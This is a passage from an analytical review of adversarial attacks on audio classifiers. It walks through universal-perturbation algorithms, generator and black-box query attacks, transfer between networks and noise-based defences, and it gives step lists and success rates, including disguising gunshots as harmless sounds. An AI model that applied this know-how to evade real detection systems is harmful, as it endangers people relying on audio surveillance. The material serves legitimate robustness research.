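The shift w · v doesn't depend on the recording x, so the signal that can lower the score by 1.6 in the earlier example with 16,000 samples does the same for any clip. Every clip labelled "siren" with a score below 1.6 loses that label. Clips already labelled "not siren" only move further from the boundary, so this signal can't fool the classifier on them.

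If a single perturbation makes a ten-class classifier label every clip "gun shot", it changes every prediction except those that were already "gun shot". In a deep network the gradient differs from clip to clip, so the attacker has to find one direction that works for many clips.

### The greedy method: add up small changes

Abdoli and colleagues adapted their first method from image research. It works through a set of crafting clips, the recordings that the attacker uses to compute v:

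1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to the next clip. If the label changes, skip this clip.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change r that makes the classifier mislabel x + v + r.
4. Add r to v, then project v back to the size limit. With a limit on the largest change, this means cutting every sample of v to between −ξ and ξ.
5. After each pass through the clips, measure the success rate on them. Stop at 90% or after 100 passes, and otherwise repeat from step 2.

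The original image version used DeepFool for step 3. Abdoli and colleagues instead used the decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), with 50 iterations per clip. Like DeepFool, DDN searches for a small perturbation, but it can also target a chosen label.

The repeated passes are necessary because a change that fools the classifier on one recording can undo the effect on another, and projection can remove part of the perturbation that worked on earlier recordings. The limit applies only to v, so x + v can leave the valid range for audio, in which case the attacker must also clip the sum.

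### The penalty method: trade loudness against success

The second method minimises one quantity over batches of 100 clips:

L = 20 log₁₀ RMS(v) + c · G

The first term is the loudness of the perturbation in decibels. G is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which falls as the wrong label's score rises relative to the right one's, and c sets how much extra loudness, in decibels, is acceptable for a given drop in G. In each round, the algorithm adds up the gradients from the batch and updates v with Adam, a standard optimiser. It stops at the same 90% success rate, or after 100 rounds.

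Unlike the greedy method, this one keeps learning from clips that already fool the classifier, until the wrong label's logit leads by the confidence parameter κ (40 in the untargeted tests and 10 in the targeted ones). It penalizes loud perturbations but sets no hard limit ξ.

Abdoli and colleagues keep the attacked audio between 0 and 1 by adding the perturbation in a transformed space and converting the sum back with the tanh function, so the same perturbation changes quiet samples more than loud ones. Adding 0.1 in the transformed space moves a sample at the midpoint, 0.5, by about 0.050, but a sample at 0.9 by only 0.017.

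The signal that reaches the classifier may not be strictly fixed, and the published examples support this. One greedy perturbation has exactly the same peak, relative to the clip, on five different sounds. The penalty perturbation for the same network varies between −17.5 and −17.9 dB on those five. The variation is small, but an attacker who adds noise to a live sound couldn't adjust that noise to each sample.

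### What the convergence proof assumes

Abdoli and colleagues prove that the penalty method converges to the quietest perturbation that succeeds on every clip. The proof assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of L and that the resulting perturbation succeeds. They note that it applies to convex problems, where any local minimum is also the global minimum. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and Adam can settle in any of them. Abdoli's 2021 doctoral thesis, *End-to-End Deep Learning for Audio Classification*, which grew out of this work, adds that the proof requires κ = 0. The main experiments used κ values of 40 and 10.

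The loudness term creates another problem for any classifier. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so L is lowest when the perturbation is silent. With c = 0.2, a perturbation with an RMS of 0.01 that gives the wrong label a lead of 40 scores −40 − 8 = −48. One with an RMS of 10⁻¹⁰ that leaves the right label 50 ahead scores −200 + 10 = −190, which counts as far better even though the perturbation doesn't fool the classifier.

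The attack therefore fails at the exact minimum that the proof relies on, but the algorithm works in practice because it stops long before reaching it. In the untargeted tests, its success rates on the crafting clips ended between 90.0% and 90.2%, just past the stopping threshold.

### Five networks, 874 test clips

The experiment used UrbanSound8K at 16,000 samples per second, with 50,999 samples per clip. Abdoli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 1,000 training clips and tested it on 874 others. Some of the test clips probably shared sound with the training clips because the split was random.

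All five target networks take the waveform as input. 1D CNN Rand is a small convolutional network. 1D CNN Gamma has the same design, but its first layer is a fixed set of filters modelled on human hearing. EnvNet-V2 is a larger network built for environmental sounds. In its first layer, SincNet learns only the upper and lower cutoff frequencies of each filter. SincNet+VGG19 passes the output of such filters to an image-recognition network.

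| Network | Greedy, untargeted | Penalty, untargeted | Greedy, targeted | Penalty, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN Rand | 41.2% | 87.6% | 67.2% | 85.4% |
| 1D CNN Gamma | 73.7% | 85.8% | 79.5% | 88.8% |
| EnvNet-V2 | 66.9% | 83.1% | 76.7% | 87.7% |
| SincNet | 88.6% | 91.9% | 89.9% | 97.1% |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 83.8% | 86.5% | 87.2% | 89.8% |

The untargeted figures are label-change rates. The targeted ones average over ten perturbations, one for each label.

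The greedy method worked less well on new clips. On 1D CNN Rand, its untargeted perturbation fooled the network on 91.1% of the clips used to craft it but only 41.2% of the test clips. The penalty method's rate fell only from 90.0% to 87.6%. A likely reason is that the greedy method stops working on a clip as soon as its label changes. This leaves many crafting clips just past the decision boundary, so the same perturbation doesn't push a slightly different recording across it.

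Loudness explains part of the penalty method's lead in the untargeted tests. Its perturbations were 2.4 to 6.2 dB louder than the greedy ones on four of the five networks, but on SincNet its perturbation was 5.9 dB quieter and still fooled the network more often. The targeted comparison is fairer because the two methods' average SNRs were within 2 dB of each other on every network. In those tests, the penalty method led by 2.6 to 18 points.

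Noise this loud can change some labels on its own, as noise did in Subramanian and colleagues' test, but it can't push them toward a chosen label. The penalty method reached a fooling rate of at least 80% for each of the ten target labels on all five networks, which is much stronger evidence of a real attack than the untargeted rates are.

### Why forcing one label looked easier than causing any error

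The targeted rate was higher than the untargeted rate on all five networks with the greedy method and on four of the five with the penalty method. A perfect search on a single clip could not produce this result.

The answer depends partly on how successes are counted. Clips that already carry the target label count as successes in a targeted attack, but as failures in an untargeted one if their label stays the same. Suppose a perturbation makes the classifier label every clip "siren". Its targeted success rate is 100%, but its fooling rate is only about 89%, because 929 of the dataset's 8,732 clips are already sirens. Based on the class counts in Abdoli's thesis, the share of clips already in the target class ranges from 4.3% for gun shots to 11.5% for each of the seven largest classes.

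The targeted and untargeted attacks also used different settings. The greedy method had a limit of 0.12 per sample for targeted attacks and 0.2 for untargeted ones, and the penalty method used different values of c and κ. Every run was set to stop at a 90% success rate on the crafting clips, so a gap of a few points on the test clips is weak evidence about which kind of attack is harder.

The untargeted search also missed better perturbations. A targeted perturbation's fooling rate is at least its success rate minus the share of clips that already had the target label. On EnvNet-V2, the perturbation aimed at "car horn" succeeded on 90.2% of clips. About 4.9% of clips are car horns, so it changed at least roughly 85.3% of labels, compared with 83.1% for the untargeted perturbation. It was also 2.5 dB quieter. On 1D CNN Gamma, the targeted perturbation's fooling rate was likewise higher, by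 at least 1.3 points, and it was 1.2 dB quieter. These differences in fooling rate are small for 874 clips, but an untargeted search should at least match what a targeted one finds.

Allowing any wrong label may make it harder to find one perturbation that works on all clips. Each clip pulls the perturbation toward its own nearest decision boundary, and these pulls can cancel, whereas a shared target label gives them a common direction.

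Some labels were easier to force than others, but the pattern depended on the network. Gun shot and car horn were among the three easiest targets on 1D CNN Rand, 1D CNN Gamma and EnvNet-V2, even though they are the rarest classes and so gain the least from recordings already in the target class. On 1D CNN Rand, the success rate was 90.5% for gun shot and 80.7% for children playing. Excluding recordings already in the target class widens that gap, to about 90% against 78%. On SincNet and SincNet+VGG19, however, gun shot was the second-hardest target.

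### Starting from a single clip

The penalty method still works, but less reliably, when the attacker has only one recording. For each class, Abdoli computed a perturbation from one random training clip and added it to all the test clips to attack the network 1D CNN Gamma. The average fooling rate was 69.8%. The average targeted success rate was 60.2%, or about 56% after excluding clips that would count as successes without the attack. With 1,000 crafting clips, the same network had fooling rates of 85.8% and 88.8%.

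κ was 90 in this test, so the perturbation had to move the one clip it was made for far past the decision boundary. A perturbation that strong evidently moves many other clips across the boundary too. It was also somewhat louder as a result, with average SNRs of 18.5 dB for untargeted attacks and 19.7 dB for targeted ones.

The fooling rate depends heavily on the choice of clip. In results from Abdoli and colleagues, the jackhammer clip gave the best untargeted perturbation, with a fooling rate of 79.6%, and the engine clip gave the worst, with 56.1%. In an earlier version of the experiment, the jackhammer clip was the worst of the ten, at 57.7%. That version ran for 86 rounds instead of 19 and averaged 70.8% untargeted and 82.6% targeted. The untargeted average was nearly the same in both versions, but the targeted average differed by 22 points. One recording per class is too few to conclude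 that jackhammers make good or bad starting material.

### How quiet are these perturbations?

These perturbations are not very quiet. The greedy method's limits of 0.12 and 0.2 are 12% and 20% of the full range, since the audio ran from 0 to 1. Abdoli and colleagues report that listeners could detect the noise but still recognised the original sounds.

Abdoli's thesis treats a perturbation as tolerable if its SNR is above 20 dB and its relative peak loudness is between −45 and −15 dB. Several perturbations do not meet this standard. In the untargeted tests, six of the ten average peaks were louder than −15 dB, and the loudest, for the penalty method on EnvNet-V2, was −10.5 dB.

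The SNRs may also be too high. Audio normally swings around zero, but audio squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 swings around 0.5. If the researchers computed the clip's RMS on the squeezed version, they counted that constant 0.5 as part of the sound. No one can hear a constant offset, so the recording would look much louder than it is. For a clip with an RMS of s around its midline, the SNR comes out too high by

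10 log₁₀(1 + 0.25 / s²)

| Clip's RMS on the usual scale, −1 to 1 | RMS around the midline, 0 to 1 | SNR too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 20.0 dB |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 14.1 dB |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 8.6 dB |

The paper gives the range but not the scaling step. The code page, sajabdoli's *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations (UAP)*, refers readers back to the paper for that step, so the published numbers are the only evidence.

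The same greedy perturbation is applied there to five clips: an idling engine, a car horn, an air conditioner, a siren and a drill. The SNR ranges only from 25.8 to 27.0 dB, so the clips must have almost the same measured RMS. Clips with equal peaks usually differ far more in RMS, as the earlier comparison of an engine drone and a gunshot showed. A constant offset of 0.5 in every clip would hide most of that difference.

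This strongly suggests an offset but doesn't prove it, because five clips could happen to be equally loud. If the offset is there, and a typical clip has an RMS of 0.1 around its midline, the penalty method's untargeted SNRs fall from 18.7–30.0 dB to about 5–16 dB. The peak comparison would also need correcting, because a sound that fills the range from 0 to 1 swings only 0.5 from its midline. The greedy limits would then be −12.4 and −8.0 dB instead of −18.4 and −14.0 dB.

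Abdoli and colleagues hoped to use auditory masking to make the noise less audible. Masking is harder for a universal perturbation than for an attack on a single clip, because the attacker must create the perturbation before knowing where the recording's loud parts are. The perturbations also performed poorly when played over the air.

### Generating the perturbation with a network

Xie, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, replaced the search with a trained generator. They used Wave-U-Net, a network designed to separate a recording into its sources, and trained it to output a perturbation instead. The network compresses the clip in several stages and then expands it again. At the most compressed stage, they insert a learned block of numbers for the target label, so one generator can target any of the ten labels.

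Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss for the target label plus a penalty on the perturbation's Euclidean length. The limit on each sample starts at 0.1 and shrinks to 0.05. Xie and colleagues found that starting with the looser limit helped training converge.

This first generator still needs each clip as input. To make a universal perturbation, they kept the trained generator but replaced its input recording with a list of adjustable numbers. They tuned these numbers over the whole training set, with a random target at each step, until the generator's output fooled the classifier on most clips.

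They tested both versions on UrbanSound8K against the 1D CNN Rand design, which labelled 83.4% of clips correctly without an attack. All the attacks had a limit of 0.05 per sample:

| Attack | Targeted success rate | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.46% | 0.05 s |
| PGD | 91.74% | 1.85 s |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.55% | 4.69 s |
| Generator, new perturbation for each clip | 92.93% | 0.05 s |
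| Generator, universal perturbation | 86.05% | None after training |

The clip-by-clip generator matched PGD and Carlini–Wagner but was 37 times as fast as PGD and 94 times as fast as Carlini–Wagner. When Xie and colleagues limited these two attacks to 0.065 seconds per clip, about the time for one iteration, their success rates were 10.08% for PGD and 11.42% for Carlini–Wagner.

Those last two rates are close to what an attacker would achieve without changing the audio, if clips that already carry the target label count as successes. The same PGD test on speaker recognition, with 109 possible speakers, had a success rate of 0.96%, close to one in 109 (0.92%). So the table's rates probably include the ten percent of clips that already carry the target label. Among the remaining clips, the universal perturbation succeeds on about 84.5% and the clip-by-clip version on about 92.1%.

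These two figures give the cleanest comparison between universal and recording-specific perturbations, because the network, the generator design and the size limit are the same. The attack did about seven or eight percentage points worse when the attacker didn't know the recording. The universal perturbations also had a reported fooling rate of 91.01%, but this counts every wrong label, apparently including mistakes the network made without an attack.

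Xie and colleagues present their 86.05% as an improvement on the 85.4% that Abdoli and colleagues' penalty method reached on the same network design. With test sets of about 870 clips, a difference of 0.65 points is too small to rank the methods. The close agreement between two groups using different methods is more useful than the ranking. The methods may differ more clearly in loudness. Xie and colleagues give a relative peak of about −18 dB, and the penalty method averaged −16.8 dB on this network. If the penalty method's audio was centred on 0.5, the real gap is about 7 dB instead of 1.

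More recent research on universal perturbations has focused on speech. *DUAP* (2026) uses surrogate models to compute perturbations that mislead speech and speaker recognition at the same time. According to *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), universal attacks on speech recognition still need perturbations large enough to make the audio noticeably noisy, even when the method tries to minimise their size. The environmental sound results come from convolutional networks that take waveforms. A transformer such as PaSST, which takes spectrograms and is trained on far more data, could respond quite differently to a fixed perturbation.

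## Does a perturbation made for one classifier fool another?

A perturbation made for one environmental sound classifier sometimes fools another, with published success rates ranging from zero to 77%. The studies used perturbations of very different loudness, and only some tested closely related networks. Perturbations generally transfer better when they are louder and when the two networks take the same input and have a similar design.

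Whether a perturbation transfers to another classifier matters for black-box attacks. The attacker can either query the real classifier many times and learn from its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope it also fools the real one.

### Learning from the classifier's answers

Natural evolution strategies estimate the gradient by trial and error. The attacker adds a little random noise u to the recording, then subtracts the same noise, and compares the loss in the two cases. If adding the noise gave the higher loss, u points partly uphill. Averaging over q random directions gives

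∇J(x) ≈ (1 / 2qσ) Σ uᵢ · [J(x + σuᵢ) − J(x − σuᵢ)]

where σ sets the size of the noise. The attacker needs only the classifier's probability for one label to compute J, but each estimate takes 2q queries.

The estimate is also rough. With q random directions and an input of n values, its cosine similarity with the true gradient is about √(q/n) when q is much smaller than n. (A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.) For 100 random directions and a clip of 220,500 samples, the similarity is about 0.02. A single random direction would typically have a similarity of 0.002, so the estimate is useful, but the attacker needs many steps.

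Alfonso Sallo and colleagues used this kind of attack on environmental sound spectrograms and set the number of steps to 500. They say it needs a very high number of queries but give no count. At 100 directions per step, 500 steps would take 100,000 queries. They average its results with those of five white-box attacks, so its own success rate is unknown.

*SirenAttack* does without gradients altogether. Its black-box version uses particle swarm optimisation, in which each particle is one candidate perturbation:

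1. Create 25 random perturbations.
2. Add each one to the clip and ask the classifier for its class probabilities.
3. Score each perturbation by how far the target label trails the most probable other label.
4. Move each perturbation partly in the direction it was already going, partly towards its own best position so far, and partly towards the best position any of them has found.
5. Repeat for up to 30 iterations. If nothing has produced the target label, start a new swarm that includes the best perturbation so far, for up to 300 rounds.

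*SirenAttack* reports the time per clip but not the number of queries. Its settings imply a maximum of 225,000 queries per clip (25 × 30 × 300). A service that answered ten queries a second would take more than six hours to answer them all, though most successful attacks presumably stop much earlier.

The goal of the tests on sound events was to disguise a threatening sound as a harmless one, such as a gunshot as a dog bark. The tests used 150 pairs of original and target sounds per dataset. The targeted success rate was 80% to 84% on UrbanSound8K and 81% to 85% on ESC-50. Average SNRs ranged from 12.8 to 19.7 dB, so the perturbations were fairly loud. The attack took an average of 4.5 to 10 minutes per clip.

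The classifiers were simple, though: two logistic models and a mixture of experts, all working on features that another program had already extracted. One of them has a reported accuracy of 99.95% on ESC-50. The test set is a tenth of that dataset, or 200 clips, so a single mistake would lower the accuracy to 99.5%. The reported figure may therefore include training clips.

### Borrowing another model

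*Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, defines the usual conditions for a transfer attack: the attacker has full access to one or more surrogate models and doesn't query the target model while computing the perturbation.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier attack, Devil's Whisper, that queried commercial speech recognition systems to build a local surrogate. It succeeded against systems including Google Assistant and Amazon Echo.

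Three studies from 2019 and 2020 report very different transfer rates for environmental sound classifiers:

| Study | What the attacker changed | Success on the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues, 2019 | Waveform, separately for each clip | 0–10% |
| Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2020 | Spectrogram image, separately for each clip | 48–77% |
| Abdoli and colleagues, untargeted | Waveform, one fixed signal | 10–70% |
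| Abdoli and colleagues, targeted, greedy method | Waveform, one fixed signal per target | 11–53% |
| Abdoli and colleagues, targeted, penalty method | Waveform, one fixed signal per target | 10–25% |

One explanation is that attacks that seek the smallest change, such as DeepFool, stop just past the decision boundary of the network they target. Another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place, so the perturbation may not cross it. A larger perturbation goes further past the first boundary and is therefore more likely to cross the second.

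### Testing the explanation on the same network

The 2019 results from Subramanian and colleagues fit this explanation. They took the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner perturbations made for each of their five networks and tried them on the other four:

| Made for | On VGG13 | On CRNN | On GCNN | On dense-mel | On dense-wav |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | – | 5.9% | 6.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CRNN | 5.7% | – | 4.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
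| GCNN | 10.0% | 6.7% | – | 0.4% | 0% |
| dense-mel | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.6% | – | 0.2% |
| dense-wav | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 0.6% | – |

Although dense-wav takes waveforms and the other four classifiers take mel spectrograms, perturbations made for dense-wav transferred to VGG13, CRNN and GCNN two to three times as often as those made for dense-mel. The dense-wav perturbations were also 10 to 14 dB louder. Most of these percentages are based on only a few clips, and each 0.2% entry is one success in 492 attempts.

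*A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, provides a better test. It used VGG13 as the surrogate and the other four networks as targets. A targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, with a random target label for each clip, ran until the target label's probability passed 0.95, the SNR fell below 20 dB or the attack reached 5,000 iterations. It succeeded on 1,479 of 1,600 test clips. The researchers then measured transfer only on clips that the target network had labelled correctly before the attack.

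| Perturbations made for VGG13, tested on | 2019, SNR about 52 dB | 2020, SNR about 29 dB | 2020, attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 5.9% | 41.4% | 23.6% |
| GCNN | 6.3% | 43.9% | 30.6% |
| dense-mel | 0.2% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| dense-wav | 0% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

The 2020 perturbations were about 14 times as large and transferred far more often. Noise alone can't explain this on CRNN and GCNN, because more than half of the clips that fooled these two networks received the label the attacker had chosen for VGG13. A random wrong label would match the attacker's choice about one time in 40.

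On dense-mel, by contrast, the perturbations seem to act like ordinary noise. If 8.9% of clips received a random wrong label, about 0.2% would receive the attacker's label by chance, which matches the reported rate. The same calculation for dense-wav gives 0.1%, close to the reported 0.2%. There is therefore little sign that the attack itself transferred to either network.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the input. Attacks transferred among VGG13, CRNN and GCNN, which all receive the same spectrogram. Dense-mel computes four times as many time frames from the same recording. But the first three networks also came from one team and share much of their design, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the input from that of the architecture.

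A perturbation's loudness was a poor predictor of whether it transferred. On CRNN, successful perturbations averaged an SNR of 28.3 dB and failed ones 29.7 dB, a small gap given a standard deviation of about 6 dB. The second network's confidence in its original label was a better predictor. On dense-wav, that label had an average probability of 0.57 for clips that transferred and 0.90 for those that didn't.

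Transfer rates also varied by type of sound. Attacks on fireworks recordings transferred to CRNN 88% of the time, about twice the overall rate for that model, but the test set has only around 30 clips for a typical class.

Training a surrogate to imitate the target did little to improve transfer. Subramanian and colleagues trained new copies of VGG13 on the probabilities that CRNN or dense-mel assigned to each clip, a technique called knowledge distillation. For the copy that imitated CRNN, the transfer rate to CRNN stayed at 41.4%, and the share of clips that received the attacker's label fell from 23.6% to 9.2%. For the copy that imitated dense-mel, transfer to dense-mel rose only from 8.9% to 12.2%. The researchers also dropped mixup, a method of blending training clips, when they trained these copies, and that change could have hidden some of the benefit of imitation.

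### Where size is not enough

Esmaeilpour and colleagues passed attacks between ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Each pair of networks received the same type of spectrogram image, and each result averages six attacks over several budgets:

| Input | Range of transfer rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 48–69% | 58% |
| Fourier | 52–74% | 62% |
| Wavelet | 51–77% | 69% |

These rates can't all come from large fixed-budget perturbations. Three of the six attacks (DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner) are designed to make small changes. Even if the other three transferred every time, an overall average of 77% would require these three to average about 55%. By the same reasoning, 43 of the study's 54 averages are too high for the smallest-change attacks to have transferred at 10% or less, as such attacks did in the 2019 study. Both calculations assume that all six attacks count equally.

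The perturbations may have been larger than necessary, because the Carlini–Wagner settings gave success a weight of at least 1 relative to size. The three networks also used the same 128-by-128 image format. The study doesn't say whether it left out clips that the second network had already mislabelled. The MFCC version of ResNet-18 got about 30% of clips wrong without an attack, so including such errors would raise the fooling rate considerably. Esmaeilpour and colleagues say in the 2022 version that they aimed to compare types of input rather than find the best surrogate, and they report that attacks transfer least between MFCC networks.

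The universal perturbations of Abdoli and colleagues allow a comparison by loudness. For their untargeted penalty method, the quietest two signals transferred worst:

| Network the signal was made for | Reported SNR | Average fooling rate on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| EnvNet-V2 | 18.7 dB | 47% |
| 1D CNN Rand | 20.4 dB | 49% |
| 1D CNN Gamma | 20.6 dB | 52% |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 23.6 dB | 24% |
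| SincNet | 30.0 dB | 15% |

The reported SNRs are probably too high, but their ranking should still be right because the signals were added to the same clips. The study has no test with random noise of equal loudness, so some of this apparent transfer could come from noise alone.

The targeted results largely rule out the possibility that the perturbations merely act as noise, which would give an average success rate of only about 10%. On other networks, the greedy method averaged 26.7%, or about 19% after removing the clips that already carried the target label. The penalty method averaged 13.3%, or about 4% after the same correction.

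This is the opposite of what the boundary explanation predicts. The penalty method pushes clips well past the boundary, while the greedy method stops using a clip as soon as its label changes. The two methods' SNRs were within 2 dB for every source network, yet the greedy signals transferred better in 19 of 20 pairs. The penalty method may have fitted its signals too closely to one network. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* describes this problem in speech recognition, where a perturbation tuned thoroughly to its surrogate can lose its effect on unseen models. Training on several surrogates helps because the perturbation has to exploit features that they share.

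### Combining a waveform network and a spectrogram network

Tian and colleagues designed their 2025 attack for an attacker who doesn't know what kind of input the target takes. When the waveform version of ResNet-18 was the only surrogate, the attack apparently fooled the mel version on just 19.0% of clips. In the other direction, the rate was 23.7%.

The adaptive inter-domain ensemble attacks both surrogates at once by mixing their logits:

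E(x) = η · f_w(x) + (1 − η) · f_s(F(x))

Here f_w is the waveform network, f_s is the spectrogram network, and F converts the recording to a mel spectrogram. With equal weights (η = 0.5), the waveform network tends to dominate, so the attack adjusts η at every step:

1. Take one trial step against each surrogate alone and one against the equal mixture.
2. Compare each surrogate's output probabilities after its own trial step with the mixture's, using cosine similarity. Call the results c_w and c_s.
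3. Compute ρ = c_s / c_w and set η = e^(k(ρ − 1)) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − 1))), with k = 3.
4. Compute the gradient of the reweighted mixture and change the waveform.

Suppose the mixture behaves exactly like the waveform network, with c_w = 1, while c_s is 0.8. Then ρ is 0.8 and η falls to about 0.35, which gives the spectrogram network nearly two thirds of the weight.

The main test used 1,000 one-second clips from UrbanSound8K, a limit of 0.01 per sample and ten steps. Two of the twelve networks were the surrogates, and the attack never used the gradients of the other ten:

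| Network | Input | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (surrogate) | Waveform | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Waveform | 62.3% | 62.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Waveform | 40.0% | 40.3% |
| LSTM-based network | Waveform | 36.9% | 37.4% |
| EfficientNet | Waveform | 35.1% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | Waveform | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-18 (surrogate) | Mel spectrogram | 73.8% | 89.8% |
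| ResNet-50 | Mel spectrogram | 56.4% | 68.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | Mel spectrogram | 44.6% | 46.8% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | Mel spectrogram | 42.5% | 45.5% |
| AST | Mel spectrogram | 28.4% | 29.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | Mel spectrogram | 5.0% | 6.1% |

The largest gain, from 73.8% to 89.8%, was on a surrogate, so it isn't evidence of better transfer. On the five unseen spectrogram networks, the average success rate rose from 35.4% to 39.3%, and ResNet-50 accounted for nearly two thirds of that increase. For AST, the only transformer in the test, the gain was six clips in 1,000. Adaptive weights helped more when Tian and colleagues used other forms of momentum, raising the success rate on AST by about five points, to between 33% and 38%.

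Adding surrogates raised the attack's success rate much more on some targets than on others. Tian and colleagues repeated the attack with four surrogates, which were the two ResNet-18 versions, the waveform DenseNet-121 and AST. The success rate on the mel DenseNet-121 rose from 46.8% with two surrogates to 55.2% with four, probably because the set now included the waveform version of the same network. The rate on the mel ResNet-50 rose only from 68.9% to 69.9%.

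Removing the mel ResNet-18 from the four surrogates lowered the fooling rate on the mel ResNet-50 from 69.9% to 39.2%, while the rate on ShuffleNetV2 stayed at 48%. One of the remaining surrogates still took spectrograms, so a shared input type wasn't enough to keep the rate on ResNet-50 high. Much of its vulnerability came from the surrogate with a similar architecture. An attacker who guesses the target's architecture correctly can therefore expect much better results than one who only knows that it takes spectrograms.

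As with the universal perturbations, there is no comparison with random noise, so the 29% on AST may include some clips whose predicted label would have changed with any noise that loud.

### Commercial services and newer models

*SirenAttack* tested transfer on real services, but for speech. The researchers made 500 altered recordings of spoken commands to fool one network into recognizing a chosen word, then submitted them to six speech recognition systems. Google's service returned the chosen word 10% of the time, IBM's 20% and the open-source Sphinx 40%. The examples include near misses such as "yeah" for "yes". Query attacks were impractical because the services return only a transcript, without probabilities.

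*If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026) looks for the part of a recording that is enough on its own to produce an audio classifier's decision, and tests whether that part is also enough for other classifiers. In roughly 35% of cases, it was. The paper suggests that an attack on such a shared part would probably transfer as well, which is plausible but still a conjecture.

The strongest evidence that inaudible perturbations don't transfer comes from speech denoisers. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* found that perturbations hidden below the threshold of hearing almost never transferred between architectures. They even failed to transfer between three trained versions of the same model, Demucs. A perturbation computed on several similar models slightly reduced the quality of an unseen model's output, but the speech remained intelligible.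 Perturbations worked better on recordings with more background noise or echo, probably because those sounds allowed them to be louder without becoming audible. Street recordings often have plenty of both, so an attacker may be able to use louder perturbations on environmental sound than on clean speech without listeners hearing them.

These transfer studies don't cover audio-language models that answer questions about environmental sound, or classifiers such as PaSST and BEATs. If a system's owner has retrained the published PaSST model on private recordings, an attacker can use the public version as a surrogate. That surrogate would have the same architecture and input as the target, and ResNet and VGG13 attacks transferred best under those conditions. But the Demucs result suggests that even closely related models can differ enough that a very quiet perturbation fails to transfer.

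## What lowers the fooling rate, and does the gain last when the limit is lifted?

Simple changes to the sound, such as added noise, undo most of the published attacks they have been tested against, but none of those attacks was designed to get past the defence. Training a network on attacked examples makes it harder to fool when the size of the perturbation is limited. When Alfonso Sallo and colleagues lifted the limit, their attacks succeeded again on every network, with perturbations about twice as large on average.

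### Noise, compression and reverb

In their second 2019 paper, Subramanian and colleagues reused the DeepFool, L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner examples they had made for five networks, but altered the sound before giving it to the network. They chose changes that might occur when someone plays a sound aloud and records it on a phone: MP3 compression, white noise, the reverb of a large hall, and resampling, which removes high frequencies by lowering the sampling rate and then raising it again.

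| Change to the sound | Attacked clips: right label restored | Attacked clips: attack's label kept | Attacked clips: another wrong label | Clean clips that lose their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 48 kbps | 50.2% | 45.0% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 15.7% | 83.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| MP3, 320 kbps | 8.3% | 91.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| White noise, 20 dB SNR | 73.7% | 3.4% | 22.9% | 13.3% |
| White noise, 40 dB SNR | 63.7% | 31.7% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
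| White noise, 60 dB SNR | 17.6% | 81.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 41.7% | 27.9% | 30.3% | 44.6% |
| Resampling to 16 kHz | 47.9% | 42.4% | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Resampling to 20 kHz | 44.9% | 47.9% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Hall reverb | 67.1% | 4.1% | 28.8% | 17.2% |

Noise at 20 dB restored the most labels, and Subramanian and colleagues call it the most consistent defence, but it also spoiled 13.3% of clean clips. Their first paper put the effect of equally loud noise at 21%, so the true figure is uncertain. Noise at 40 dB restored ten percentage points fewer labels but spoiled only 2.1% of clean clips.

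The better choice depends on how often attacks happen. Let q be the share of clips that someone has attacked, and suppose every attack would succeed without a defence. The total error is then

0.133(1 − q) + 0.263q with noise at 20 dB

0.021(1 − q) + 0.363q with noise at 40 dB

The louder noise, at 20 dB, gives fewer errors than the quieter noise, at 40 dB, only if q is above about 0.53. Noise at 40 dB beats no defence once q passes about 0.03, so it would be the sensible setting for nearly any real system. The exception is a system whose owner fears one particular wrong label. There 20 dB is better, because it leaves the attack's label on only 3.4% of clips.

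Adding noise lowers the fooling rate here largely because the perturbations were quiet, averaging 50 to 56 dB below the recordings. Noise 20 or 40 dB below the recordings drowns out the perturbations, but noise 60 dB below is quieter than they are and does little.

The 73.7% rate also means that many attacked clips lie in small pockets of the wrong label, with the right label on most sides. If the class boundary near an attacked clip were flat, random noise would push the clip back across it less than half the time, because noise is as likely to push one way as the other.

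Results varied widely between networks. Noise at 20 dB restored 97.9% of attacked clips on dense-mel but 58.7% on VGG13. Resampling to 20 kHz, which removes everything above 10 kHz, restored 97.6% on dense-wav and 72.4% on dense-mel. The average across all networks was 44.9%, so the other three averaged only about 18%. The perturbations made for dense-wav, which takes the waveform as input, evidently depended on frequencies above 10 kHz.

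The type of sound mattered too. Noise worked well for drums on VGG13, and reverb for the clarinet. Neither restored the correct label for any attacked gunshot. This is weak evidence because the tests included only six gunshot recordings, but missing a gunshot would be a serious failure for a surveillance system.

### Turning the volume down

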